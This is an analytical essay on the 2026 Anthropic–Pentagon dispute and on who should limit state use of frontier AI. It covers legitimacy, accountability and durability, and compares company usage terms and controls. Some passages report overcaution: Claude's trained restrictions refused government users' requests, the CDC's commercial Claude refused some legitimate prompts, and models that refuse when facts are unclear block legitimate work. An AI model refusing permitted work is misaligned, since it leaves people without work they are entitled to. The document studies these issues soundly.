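# Who Should Set the Limits on State Use of Frontier AI Models

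## The question and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The same model that drafts a company's emails can summarise intelligence reports or compare plans for a military operation, and governments now buy access to such models for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. They can do so lawfully through ordinary procurement, but what they may do with the models afterwards is less settled. Who decides what a state may not do with a model that can read millions of records or help pick targets?

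Limits on state use of AI models can come from the company that sells the model, the executive that uses it, or a legislature whose statutes the courts enforce. In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, and the US Department of Defense fought openly over which of these should set the limits. The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude two uses, but the Pentagon would accept no exclusions beyond those already in law. Chatham House, a London policy institute, observed in *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) that the most consequential decisions about AI's uses are being made in contract negotiations rather than in legislatures.

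### What a frontier model adds to surveillance and targeting

A phone's location history, a list of websites or a set of contacts reveals fairly little by itself. Someone has to link the records to the same person and work out what they mean together, and the hours this takes have limited how many people an agency can study closely. A frontier model can do this work with far less human labor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rested much of the company's case on this point in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that American agencies can already buy detailed records of citizens' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that the intelligence agencies have themselves acknowledged that the practice raises privacy concerns. A powerful model can assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically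 and for very large numbers of people. This requires no new power to collect data, so a law that restricts only collection would not prevent it.

Targeting is the process by which armed forces find, identify, approve and strike a person or object, and they can use a model at any step. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, describes "decision-support" systems that help combine intelligence from many sources, plan operations and shape the choice of targets. A person still approves the strike, but the paper warns that the software's influence on that person is hard to audit afterwards. It also mentions an allegation that US forces used Claude, inside software from the contractor Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

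An autonomous weapon goes further because, once activated, it selects and engages targets without any more human action. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described how Claude could do this by classifying an object as a military target, determining that it met the criteria for attack, and launching the weapon. The court did not find that anyone had used Claude this way. Anthropic's weapons restriction covered only such autonomous use. As Dorsey and colleagues point out, it might well allow a model to propose targets to a human officer, and the surveillance restriction presumably allows mass surveillance of non-Americans.

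### The three sources of limits

A usage policy is a set of contractually binding rules on what a company's customers may do with its model. Anthropic wrote a looser policy for the Pentagon than for its commercial customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, while prohibiting "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare." Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the prohibition and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

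Executive discretion is the freedom of a president, minister or agency to decide within existing law, and to change its own rules. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, used it on January 9, 2026, when he issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every contract through which the department buys AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the company. A successor could withdraw the instruction without anyone's consent, just as Hegseth issued it.

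Legislative authorization means a statute that permits a government activity and states its conditions. One example is 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which governs buying technology rather than using it. Congress enacted it after finding in 2010 that global supply chains left military networks open to attack. It allows the secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems as a "supply chain risk". The secretary must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. A court can then check whether the secretary did these things. Dorsey and colleagues find that rules of this kind are missing for the military use of AI itself.

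### How the two sides came to disagree

Neither side disputes the main events, which the District Court set out on August 27, 2026 in a ruling largely in Anthropic's favor. A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel exclusion of Claude under another statute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed that case as still open in November, with a request for rehearing pending.

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Washington Times (2026) traces the Pentagon's use to an arrangement with Palantir late that year. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up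 to $200 million. A month later the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the federal government, agreed to make Claude Gov available to all three branches.

Both restrictions were in force all this time, and the Pentagon identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026, so it is hard to argue that the restrictions were intolerable from the start. They may still have become intolerable later, since a customer may accept a term in one deployment and reject it in the next.

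The next deployment was GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. During talks about it in the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued about this by email and exchanged draft clauses.

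Anthropic defended the two restrictions on different grounds. Its argument on weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but said that today's models make too many errors to run them and that nobody has yet built the oversight they would need. The company offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability. Its argument on surveillance was one of principle. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, and Amodei argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. Better models would therefore weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen the objection to surveillance.

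Anthropic denied wanting any say over operations. Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the department, not to private companies, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. To the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected a single mission. Anthropic told the court that it would not give up limits it considered essential because doing so "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded."

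Defense officials argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint answer for the armed forces, and that law already governs what those forces do, so a supplier has no business overriding their judgment about a lawful use. Dorsey and colleagues report that they also made a practical argument that military operations unfold in grey zones, where a categorical ban written in advance may block something nobody had in mind when drafting it. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but to an officer in the middle of an operation, having to call a vendor for permission looks very much like a veto. This is probably the Pentagon's best evidence that a policy about "high-level usage areas", as Amodei later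 called them, could give the company a role in operations.

Yet the Pentagon also denied wanting to do either of the things that Anthropic prohibited. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal. He also denied that it wanted autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might come from how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance", and the two public statements support this explanation for surveillance. Parnell disclaimed something illegal, but Amodei's main example was the analysis of purchased records, which current law allows. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon could use Claude to analyze those records without contradicting Parnell's statement.

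### The ultimatum and the designations

On February 24, 2026, Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. By Heck's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

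Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as indispensable. They are not strictly contradictory, because a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and dependence makes the distrust more serious. Until shortly before, Anthropic had provided the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But Hegseth said nothing at the meeting about Claude being unsafe, insecure or open to tampering, which counts against reading the threats this way.

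The Pentagon sent what officials called their best and final offer on the night of February 25. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the new wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will." Amodei publicly rejected the offer the next day but promised to help with a smooth transition if the Pentagon chose another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency, in a post on Truth Social, to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution." A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner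 of the military could do any business with it. He demanded "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose, and wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Neither post cited legal authority, as the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*. Hours later, OpenAI, a rival developer, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

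Civilian agencies complied within days. The Treasury ended its use of Claude, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a pending request to use the model. The military moved more slowly. Chatham House cites reports that the military used Anthropic's models in strikes on Iran that same weekend.

The formal reasons came after the announcement, in a four-page memorandum by Michael dated March 2. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a war, leaving the Pentagon with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He argued that the risk had grown during the negotiations, as the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed an approval role in operations, grew hostile in the press, and questioned a use of its technology during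 active operations. The D.C. Circuit later gave weight to a related worry, that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic answered the fear of sabotage with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Michael also gave more space to the company's conduct in the press than one would expect in an assessment of technical risk.

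Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. The next day Anthropic received two letters, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an update from the law firm Wiley. One invoked section 3252, which requires the danger to come from an "adversary", and the other invoked 41 U.S.C. § 4713, a 2018 statute that allows it to come from "any person". Michael had written "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei that morning about the latest draft of the contract.

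The Pentagon publicly confirmed the designation on March 5 (Toropin, 2026) and notified Congress. Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts, far less than Hegseth had announced on X. He also offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the changeover. In a memorandum that the District Court dates to March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks, and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

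## Tests for a good limit: legitimacy, accountability and durability

When Hegseth wrote that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces, he objected to who had set the limit. Someone could agree with him and still think the limit was wise, or doubt that the Pentagon's own rules would outlast its next secretary. These are separate judgments, and political theory has fairly exact tools for each.

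### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the right to decide for others, and it matters most to the people who lose by a decision. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) treats it as the source of an obligation to comply with policies that go against one's own interests, even when evading them would be easy and safe. The more a policy interferes with life, liberty or property, the stronger the justification it needs, so surveillance and targeting need some of the strongest.

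Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy from output legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from processes that respond to what the governed want, such as elections. Output legitimacy comes from institutions whose policies generally solve common problems and whose safeguards, such as independent courts, prevent abuse. An institution earns it when people can trust it to decide well repeatedly, not just once by luck. Defenders of an independent central bank rely mostly on output legitimacy, though elected legislators wrote the bank's mandate and can usually revoke it.

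Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, treats the process between input and output, or "throughput", as a third criterion of legitimacy. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by whether policy-makers are accountable and whether the process is transparent, inclusive and open. A good process cannot make up for bad results or for citizens who had no say, but a bad process can discredit both a popular mandate and a successful policy.

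It helps to know who authorized a limit on AI, how they made it and how well it turned out. Only the first two bear on the right to decide, because if good results were sufficient, anyone who happened to be right would be entitled to rule. The right to decide also differs from popularity. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" to mean the widespread belief among those subject to power that its holder exercises it rightfully. Such beliefs affect whether people cooperate, but people can be wrong about a government program, especially one they have never heard of.

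### Power that its holder can use at will

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, the philosopher Philip Pettit prefers theories on which the will of the state must not dominate its citizens, however much good it does them. People are dominated when they are exposed to someone with "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains this phrase of Pettit's with the case of a slave whose kind master never uses the whip. If freedom were simply the absence of interference, this slave would be largely free, and would become freer by learning to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit and other republicans find that absurd, because the master could change his mind at any time and nothing would stop him.

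An agency that could use a model to search through anyone's life has this kind of power even if it chooses not to use it. If a company's usage policy is the only obstacle, people still depend on someone's goodwill, although depending on the company's may well be better than depending on the agency's.

Philosophers have proposed two definitions of arbitrary power. On the procedural definition, power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it and would still do so if circumstances changed. On the democratic definition, the people affected must control it themselves. Arbitrary power need not be random, since a master who behaves predictably still holds it. Discretion alone doesn't make power arbitrary either, because a public body can have discretion and still answer for the ends it serves. Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the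 key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her the key, but he does so on her instructions, so she controls the power he has over her.

Critics reply that this amounts to asking for secure non-interference, since nothing is missing if the kind master is certain to stay kind. Pettit answers that there are several ways to make interference unlikely, such as improving the master's character or reducing the master's power, and that they are not equally good. The difference matters in practice for limits on state use of AI. A promise by trustworthy officials may produce the same conduct for years as a binding rule, but only the rule would still constrain untrustworthy officials who replaced them.

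### Accountability

Mark Bovens writes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* that the word "accountability" has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These elements are usually shortened to information, debate and consequences.

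The consequences may be informal, such as a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation. Someone other than the forum may also impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament punishes it. But consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

Accountability differs from transparency, consultation and control, though all three often go by that name. An agency that publishes how many queries it ran through a model is transparent, but nobody has questioned it. Consultation gives outsiders a say before a decision, whereas accountability comes afterwards. Control is broader than accountability, since a supplier that can switch off a model has some control over its customer even if the customer has never had to explain anything to it.

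A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied them to AI systems already under some form of oversight. One was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Trade secrecy blocks access to information about how it works, and neither the developer nor the jurisdiction has to justify errors before a designated forum, although several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn such tools. The US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical AI meets all three conditions. The agency reviews devices before sale and collects reports of harm afterwards, its advisory committees meet in public, and it can order recalls. The ratings are one person's judgment, but COMPAS's worse rating is hard to blame on the technology, because COMPAS is a simple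 statistical model that any trained reviewer could check if given access.

Military and intelligence uses add what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Suppose an analyst uses a model on a contractor's software to propose a target, and a commander approves it. An outsider may be unable to tell who contributed what. The body reviewing the decision can hold the organization responsible, its head, every member, or each person for their own part. Bovens thinks the last option is the most morally adequate, but it needs the most information, which secrecy makes scarce.

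It also matters who is accountable. An agency that uses a model may answer to a court for breaking a limit, while whoever wrote the limit answers to nobody for making it too loose or too strict.

### Durability

Durability is how well a limit survives a change of government, supplier, company leadership or circumstances. A good way to estimate it is to count the people who would have to agree to remove the limit, whom George Tsebelis (2002) calls veto players in *Veto Players*. Changing an American statute requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers if the president vetoes the change. A secretary can withdraw a secretary's memorandum without anyone else's agreement. A company's leadership can drop a usage restriction at any time, since the government customer is unlikely to insist on keeping it.

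The distance between the veto players' preferences matters as well as the number of players. Suppose that on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a total ban), current law is at 6, and each player prefers whatever is closest to their own ideal. A president whose ideal is 3 would accept anything between 0 and 6. A House at 4 would accept anything between 2 and 6, and a Senate at 5 anything between 4 and 6. All three can agree only on something between 4 and 6, so they may weaken the limit but cannot abolish it. A president who could decide alone would choose 3. If the Senate's ideal were 7, the three could not agree on any change.

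The House makes no difference in this example, since the range would still run from 4 to 6 without it. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) says that the others "absorb" a veto player who stands between them. If one perfectly disciplined party held the presidency and both chambers, the three would count as one. Tsebelis treated this as hypothetical for the United States, but a milder version is common, so a statute's protection can shrink at an election even if its text doesn't change.

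A limit's durability also depends on how long it takes to repeal. Tsebelis mentions that Britain's House of Lords has killed bills it could not veto by delaying them until an election. If a limit takes a year to repeal, its defenders have a year to organize, provided they know about the attempt. Legislatures mostly vote in public, but a department can quietly replace an internal rule, and a company can quietly amend a confidential contract.

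Durability is not good in itself. Tsebelis is explicitly agnostic about stability, because whether people want it depends on whether they like the status quo. Where no limit exists yet, the veto players who would protect a statute can also stop it from passing. A durable rule can also outlast the reasons for it, so a ban on autonomous weapons that rests on the unreliability of current models should be easier to lift than one that rests on a fundamental right.

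The wording of a statute may last far longer than its meaning. When the veto players disagree, they cannot pass a correction, so courts and officials can interpret the statute with some freedom and little fear of being overruled. Tsebelis explains the US Supreme Court's role in school desegregation and reproductive rights partly in this way. Legislators can guard against this by writing detailed procedures into the law, and he expects divided governments to do so.

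### Reach and enforceability

A limit has reach if it applies to a use regardless of which model or supplier is involved. Anthropic's restrictions applied only to Claude, so they did not limit what the Pentagon did with OpenAI's models. A statute that barred an agency from compiling profiles of people without a warrant would apply to both companies' models, and to profiles compiled by hand. Statutes can also lack reach, as when a law covers collecting records but not analyzing them.

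Enforceability is whether someone can detect a breach and then stop or punish it. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, observes that private associations govern their members either through voluntary compliance or by relying on the state's laws and enforcement. When a company's customer is the state and the state does not comply voluntarily, the company must ask one part of the state to enforce a private contract against another. The company must also find out about the breach, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its models.

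Enforcement and accountability can each exist without the other. Software that blocks a forbidden request enforces a limit without anyone having to explain themselves. A parliamentary committee may force an official out of office over a program that continues to run.

### Three hard examples

Suppose a company refuses to let an intelligence agency run its model over the purchased location records of an entire population. Ten years later, nearly everyone agrees that the refusal prevented serious abuse, but no voter or legislator authorized it. The company might improve its procedure by publishing its reasons, consulting critics and setting up an appeals board. Abiri considers a real board of this kind, the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post, and concludes that such procedures can legitimate how a company uses its power but not why it should have that power.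 Output legitimacy would require the company to decide well in general, which one good refusal does not show.

A company that declines to sell something is arguably not governing anyone, and people do not normally need a mandate to refuse a sale. This lowers the standard of legitimacy the company must meet, but it does not make the company's policy more durable or accountable. New management could quickly reverse the policy, a competitor could soon take the contract, and the people the policy protected would have no forum in which to demand an explanation.

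A president might campaign on a promise to use AI to compile files on an unpopular minority, win by a wide margin, and give the order. The order's authorization would look strong, but Scharpf argues that majority rule is justified only if the majority gives some weight to the minority's welfare, and a hostile majority does not. In his account, this is why democracies everywhere add rules about what governments must not do, and courts to apply them. Elections are a poor forum for holding this president accountable, because most voters approve of the order. A court is better placed to do so if it has a rule to apply and the president obeys its rulings.

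The order is easy to condemn under Pettit's theory as long as it rests on one person's will. If the president's party enacts the program as a statute, with published criteria and a right of appeal, the power is no longer arbitrary on the procedural definition, although the minority is scarcely better off. Republican theorists have deliberately kept injustice out of the definition of arbitrary power, since otherwise "freedom" would become another word for everything good. As a result, oppression by clear rules can pass their procedural test. The democratic definition does better, because it requires an equal share of control and a permanently outvoted group can say that it has none. By the durability test, the order was the lesser danger, since the next president could have revoked it in a day, while the statute may last for decades.

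The third example begins with a statute that appears to pass every test. After open debate, a legislature allows an agency to examine records "relevant to" a terrorism investigation, and requires a judge's approval. The agency's lawyers then argue in a closed court that everyone's records are relevant, because a model might find a connection in any of them. The judge agrees in a secret opinion. (American surveillance law has a history of such secret readings.) The legislature authorized the words, but hardly this use of them. A handful of lawyers and one judge have changed what the statute permits without changing its text. The three veto players who protect the text now also protect the new reading, since reversing it would take a new statute and most legislators do not know the reading exists.

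The agency may still be accountable, because the forum Bovens requires can meet behind closed doors. All three conditions hold if a legislative committee sees the opinion, can question the agency and can cut off its money. If the committee's members may read the opinion but can neither discuss it with colleagues nor act on it, they have little more than information. Secrecy damages legitimacy more than accountability, because voters cannot approve or reject a rule they have never seen. It also does more damage to the procedural form of Pettit's condition, which requires that everyone concerned know the rules.

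### What the tests leave open

There is no formula for how much procedural weakness a good outcome can excuse. Scharpf holds that success on one dimension cannot fully make up for failure on another, which leaves room for it to do so partly, to an unknown degree. Rost treats each of his criteria as necessary, so an arrangement that fails one has an identifiable defect, but the criteria do not show which of two arrangements with different defects is better. Republican theorists disagree about how to weigh freedom from domination against freedom from interference.

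Higher stakes do not settle the matter either. Scharpf's principle that threats to life and liberty need stronger justification favors insisting on proper authority. But the result also matters more when lives are at stake, and few people would want an engineer to help with a massacre just because it was properly authorized. One reason to lean toward procedure in ordinary cases is that people can check who authorized a decision on the day it is made. The outcome may take years to appear, and everyone involved will predict that their own choice will turn out well.

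The tests also leave open whose consent counts. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for anyone responsible. Surveillance and targeting abroad raise the same problem more severely. A foreigner whose messages an American agency reads has authorized neither Congress nor Anthropic to set the limits, so input legitimacy gives that person no reason to prefer one to the other. It would matter to them whether the limit covers foreigners at all and whether any court would hear their complaint.

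## How AI companies restrict what governments do with their models

A company that sells a model to a government can restrict its use in five ways. It can write terms into the contract, train the model to refuse some requests, run filters that block or record requests, choose which version of the model the customer gets, and stop supplying it. How well each works depends mostly on whose computers run the model. When the company runs the model, its staff can watch for misuse and close an account. They can do much less on a classified network, which has no link to the public internet.

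### What Anthropic could see and stop

Claude Gov is the best-documented example, because Anthropic had to explain in court how it works. The main protection was the usage policy, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, so it would have learned of a breach only if the customer, a contractor or a journalist revealed it.

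Even asking questions about the use of Claude counted against Anthropic. During one military operation, an Anthropic executive made a comment about it to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the case against Anthropic, later cited the comment as a sign of hostility, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

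Contract terms have some force because agencies often keep to the contracts they sign. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* cites a report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's usage policy, which suggests they were following it.

A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests. These refusals go wherever the model goes, so they work even on an isolated network where nobody monitors its use. But they are imprecise. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, presumably because a question about a dangerous pathogen looks much the same whoever asks it. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the service to suit the agency's work.

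Training a model to observe Anthropic's two restrictions on the Pentagon would be harder still, because they depend on nationality, scale and human approval, all of which a user can leave out of a prompt. A model that receives a batch of phone records may be unable to determine whether the people in them are Americans, or whether a thousand other copies of it are processing similar batches. It also can't determine whether an officer will review the target it proposes. If a company trains its model to refuse whenever these facts are unclear, the model will refuse legitimate work.

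Filters are separate programs that read what goes into a model and what comes out. On the commercial version of Claude, they can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may then warn a customer, slow its access, or suspend or close the account. Claude Gov has only a reduced version of these filters, which gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the scores. An inspector or congressional committee might find them very useful but would have to get them from the government.

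A company has the most control over updates when a model runs on its own servers, where staff can change it at any time. A Claude model deployed in the Pentagon's systems, however, is static. Anthropic cannot patch it and has to train a new model to replace it. Anthropic decides which replacement to offer, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before anyone uses it, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

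The same arrangement weakens the company's threat to withdraw, since ending the contract would not switch off a model already in place. The company could still refuse to supply the next model, which gives it some leverage because models become outdated within months.

Some writers regard any such leverage as a danger to the state. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that suppliers can shape military decisions through usage rules, updates and the possibility of withdrawal, even without ill intent. They propose that armed forces control the logs, the approval rules and the choice of model version, and make every commercial model replaceable. Their argument is conceptual, with no system tested. Evidence in the court record indicates that the Pentagon already had much of this control with Claude Gov, but it had no replacement for the model until shortly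 before the dispute.

### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI tried to keep more control. According to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon reaches its models only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs the filters and can update them. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government's users, and the company may end the contract if the government breaks its terms. OpenAI argued that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, which is a fair description of Claude Gov. It also argued that its own arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

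This would fix several of the weaknesses described above, because a company that runs the servers can block a request, study a pattern of requests, and cut off service. But OpenAI's filters, like trained refusals, can only act on what passes through the system, and the facts that make a use forbidden may lie outside it. The cleared staff may notice more, but secrecy rules will presumably limit whom they can tell, which makes it hard for outsiders to check OpenAI's assurances.

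OpenAI also argued that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because that would require running them on the weapon itself. This holds for weapons that must work without a connection. But a drone with a reliable data link could in principle be directed by a model in a distant data center, so the contract's wording still matters.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He wrote it hours after Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, and Anthropic's own arrangement had offered less technical control, so the remark deserves little weight without evidence about how the filters perform. Neither company has published such evidence from classified use.

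### The terms compared

The actual wording of the restrictions differs more than the companies' public statements suggest. Anthropic's wording appears in the District Court's order, and OpenAI's appears in its own announcement. The Next Web quotes the wording Google accepted in spring 2026, when it agreed to supply its Gemini models for classified work.

| Company | General permission | Surveillance | Weapons |
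|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy for the Pentagon, January 2026) | Listed uses, such as foreign intelligence analysis | No "mass surveillance of Americans" | No "lethal autonomous warfare" |
| OpenAI (as amended March 2, 2026) | "all lawful purposes" | Not "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | Not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law or department policy requires human control |
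| Google (spring 2026) | "any lawful government purpose" | "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control" | The same wording for autonomous weapons, "including target selection" |

Elon Musk's company xAI also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Fortune (2026).

The first version of OpenAI's surveillance clause, published on February 28, prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law. It would have done little about the purchased records that worried Amodei. After widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language that forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The amended contract is more explicit about purchased data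 than the phrase "mass surveillance of Americans", and it covers surveillance of a single person as well as of a population.

The added clauses still have gaps. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may leave unprotected the people whose records an agency collects while looking for someone else. The first clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a lawyer could read either as the reason for the prohibition or as a limit on it. OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement, but it described this as something the department had "affirmed", and the added clauses do not mention it. The Intercept (2026) found the company's explanations so muddled that they raised new doubts about what it would do for the government.

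The weapons clause depends on rules that the Pentagon can write. If the department stopped requiring human control over some weapon, and no law required it, the clause on its face would no longer apply. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes make no difference. But the clauses it published give a date for only one policy, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and none for "Department policy". Unless another clause settles the matter, the two sides could reasonably disagree about which version of that policy applies.

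Google's contract uses "should not", which is weaker than "shall not", and the quoted words do not specify who decides what oversight is "appropriate". Read literally, the sentence permits domestic mass surveillance if there is appropriate oversight. But it is broader in one way, because it mentions target selection, which Anthropic's restriction does not.

For other customers, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is far stricter than any of these. It prohibits tracking people without their consent, including through "analysis of previously collected data", and prohibits software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". Anthropic also reserves the right to sign looser contracts with some government customers where the safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". Readers of the public policy therefore cannot tell what a particular agency may do.

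Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page from 2025, lists what the company considers before making an exception for a government agency. These factors include the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and the "degree of independent and democratic oversight" it faces. Anthropic was prepared to relax its own limits on agencies where legislatures and other bodies already imposed some.

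### How quickly the terms changed

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage for targeting. Employees protested, several resigned, and management let the contract lapse. Google then pledged not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the pledge in February 2025. A year later, close to 600 employees signed a letter against the classified Gemini deal, but leadership held firm, Fortune reports. Managers had chosen to yield to staff pressure in 2018, and nothing obliged them to do so again.

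OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and about two years later it was supplying models for classified networks. It says it held back from classified work until its safeguards were ready. This may well be true, and companies should revise their rules as they learn more about their models, but the people who judge whether the safeguards are ready also gain from the sale.

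Anthropic also loosened its restrictions quickly. On the 2025 help page, it let selected agencies use its models for foreign intelligence analysis but kept every other restriction, including those on weapons, domestic surveillance and "malicious cyber operations". By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, and eventually the company insisted on only two restrictions. It kept those two under severe pressure, so a company's limits can last when its leaders care enough about them. Anthropic has also reworded its public rules on law enforcement, and said the change made them clearer without altering what they allow.

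AI companies have loosened their restrictions overall since 2024, but some changes went the other way. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms within days. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The clearest example of a company withdrawing a service from a state comes from cloud computing. Microsoft sells storage and AI services to the Israeli military through its Azure cloud. In May 2025, after employees and others raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. It found no evidence that the military had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people, but said it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers.

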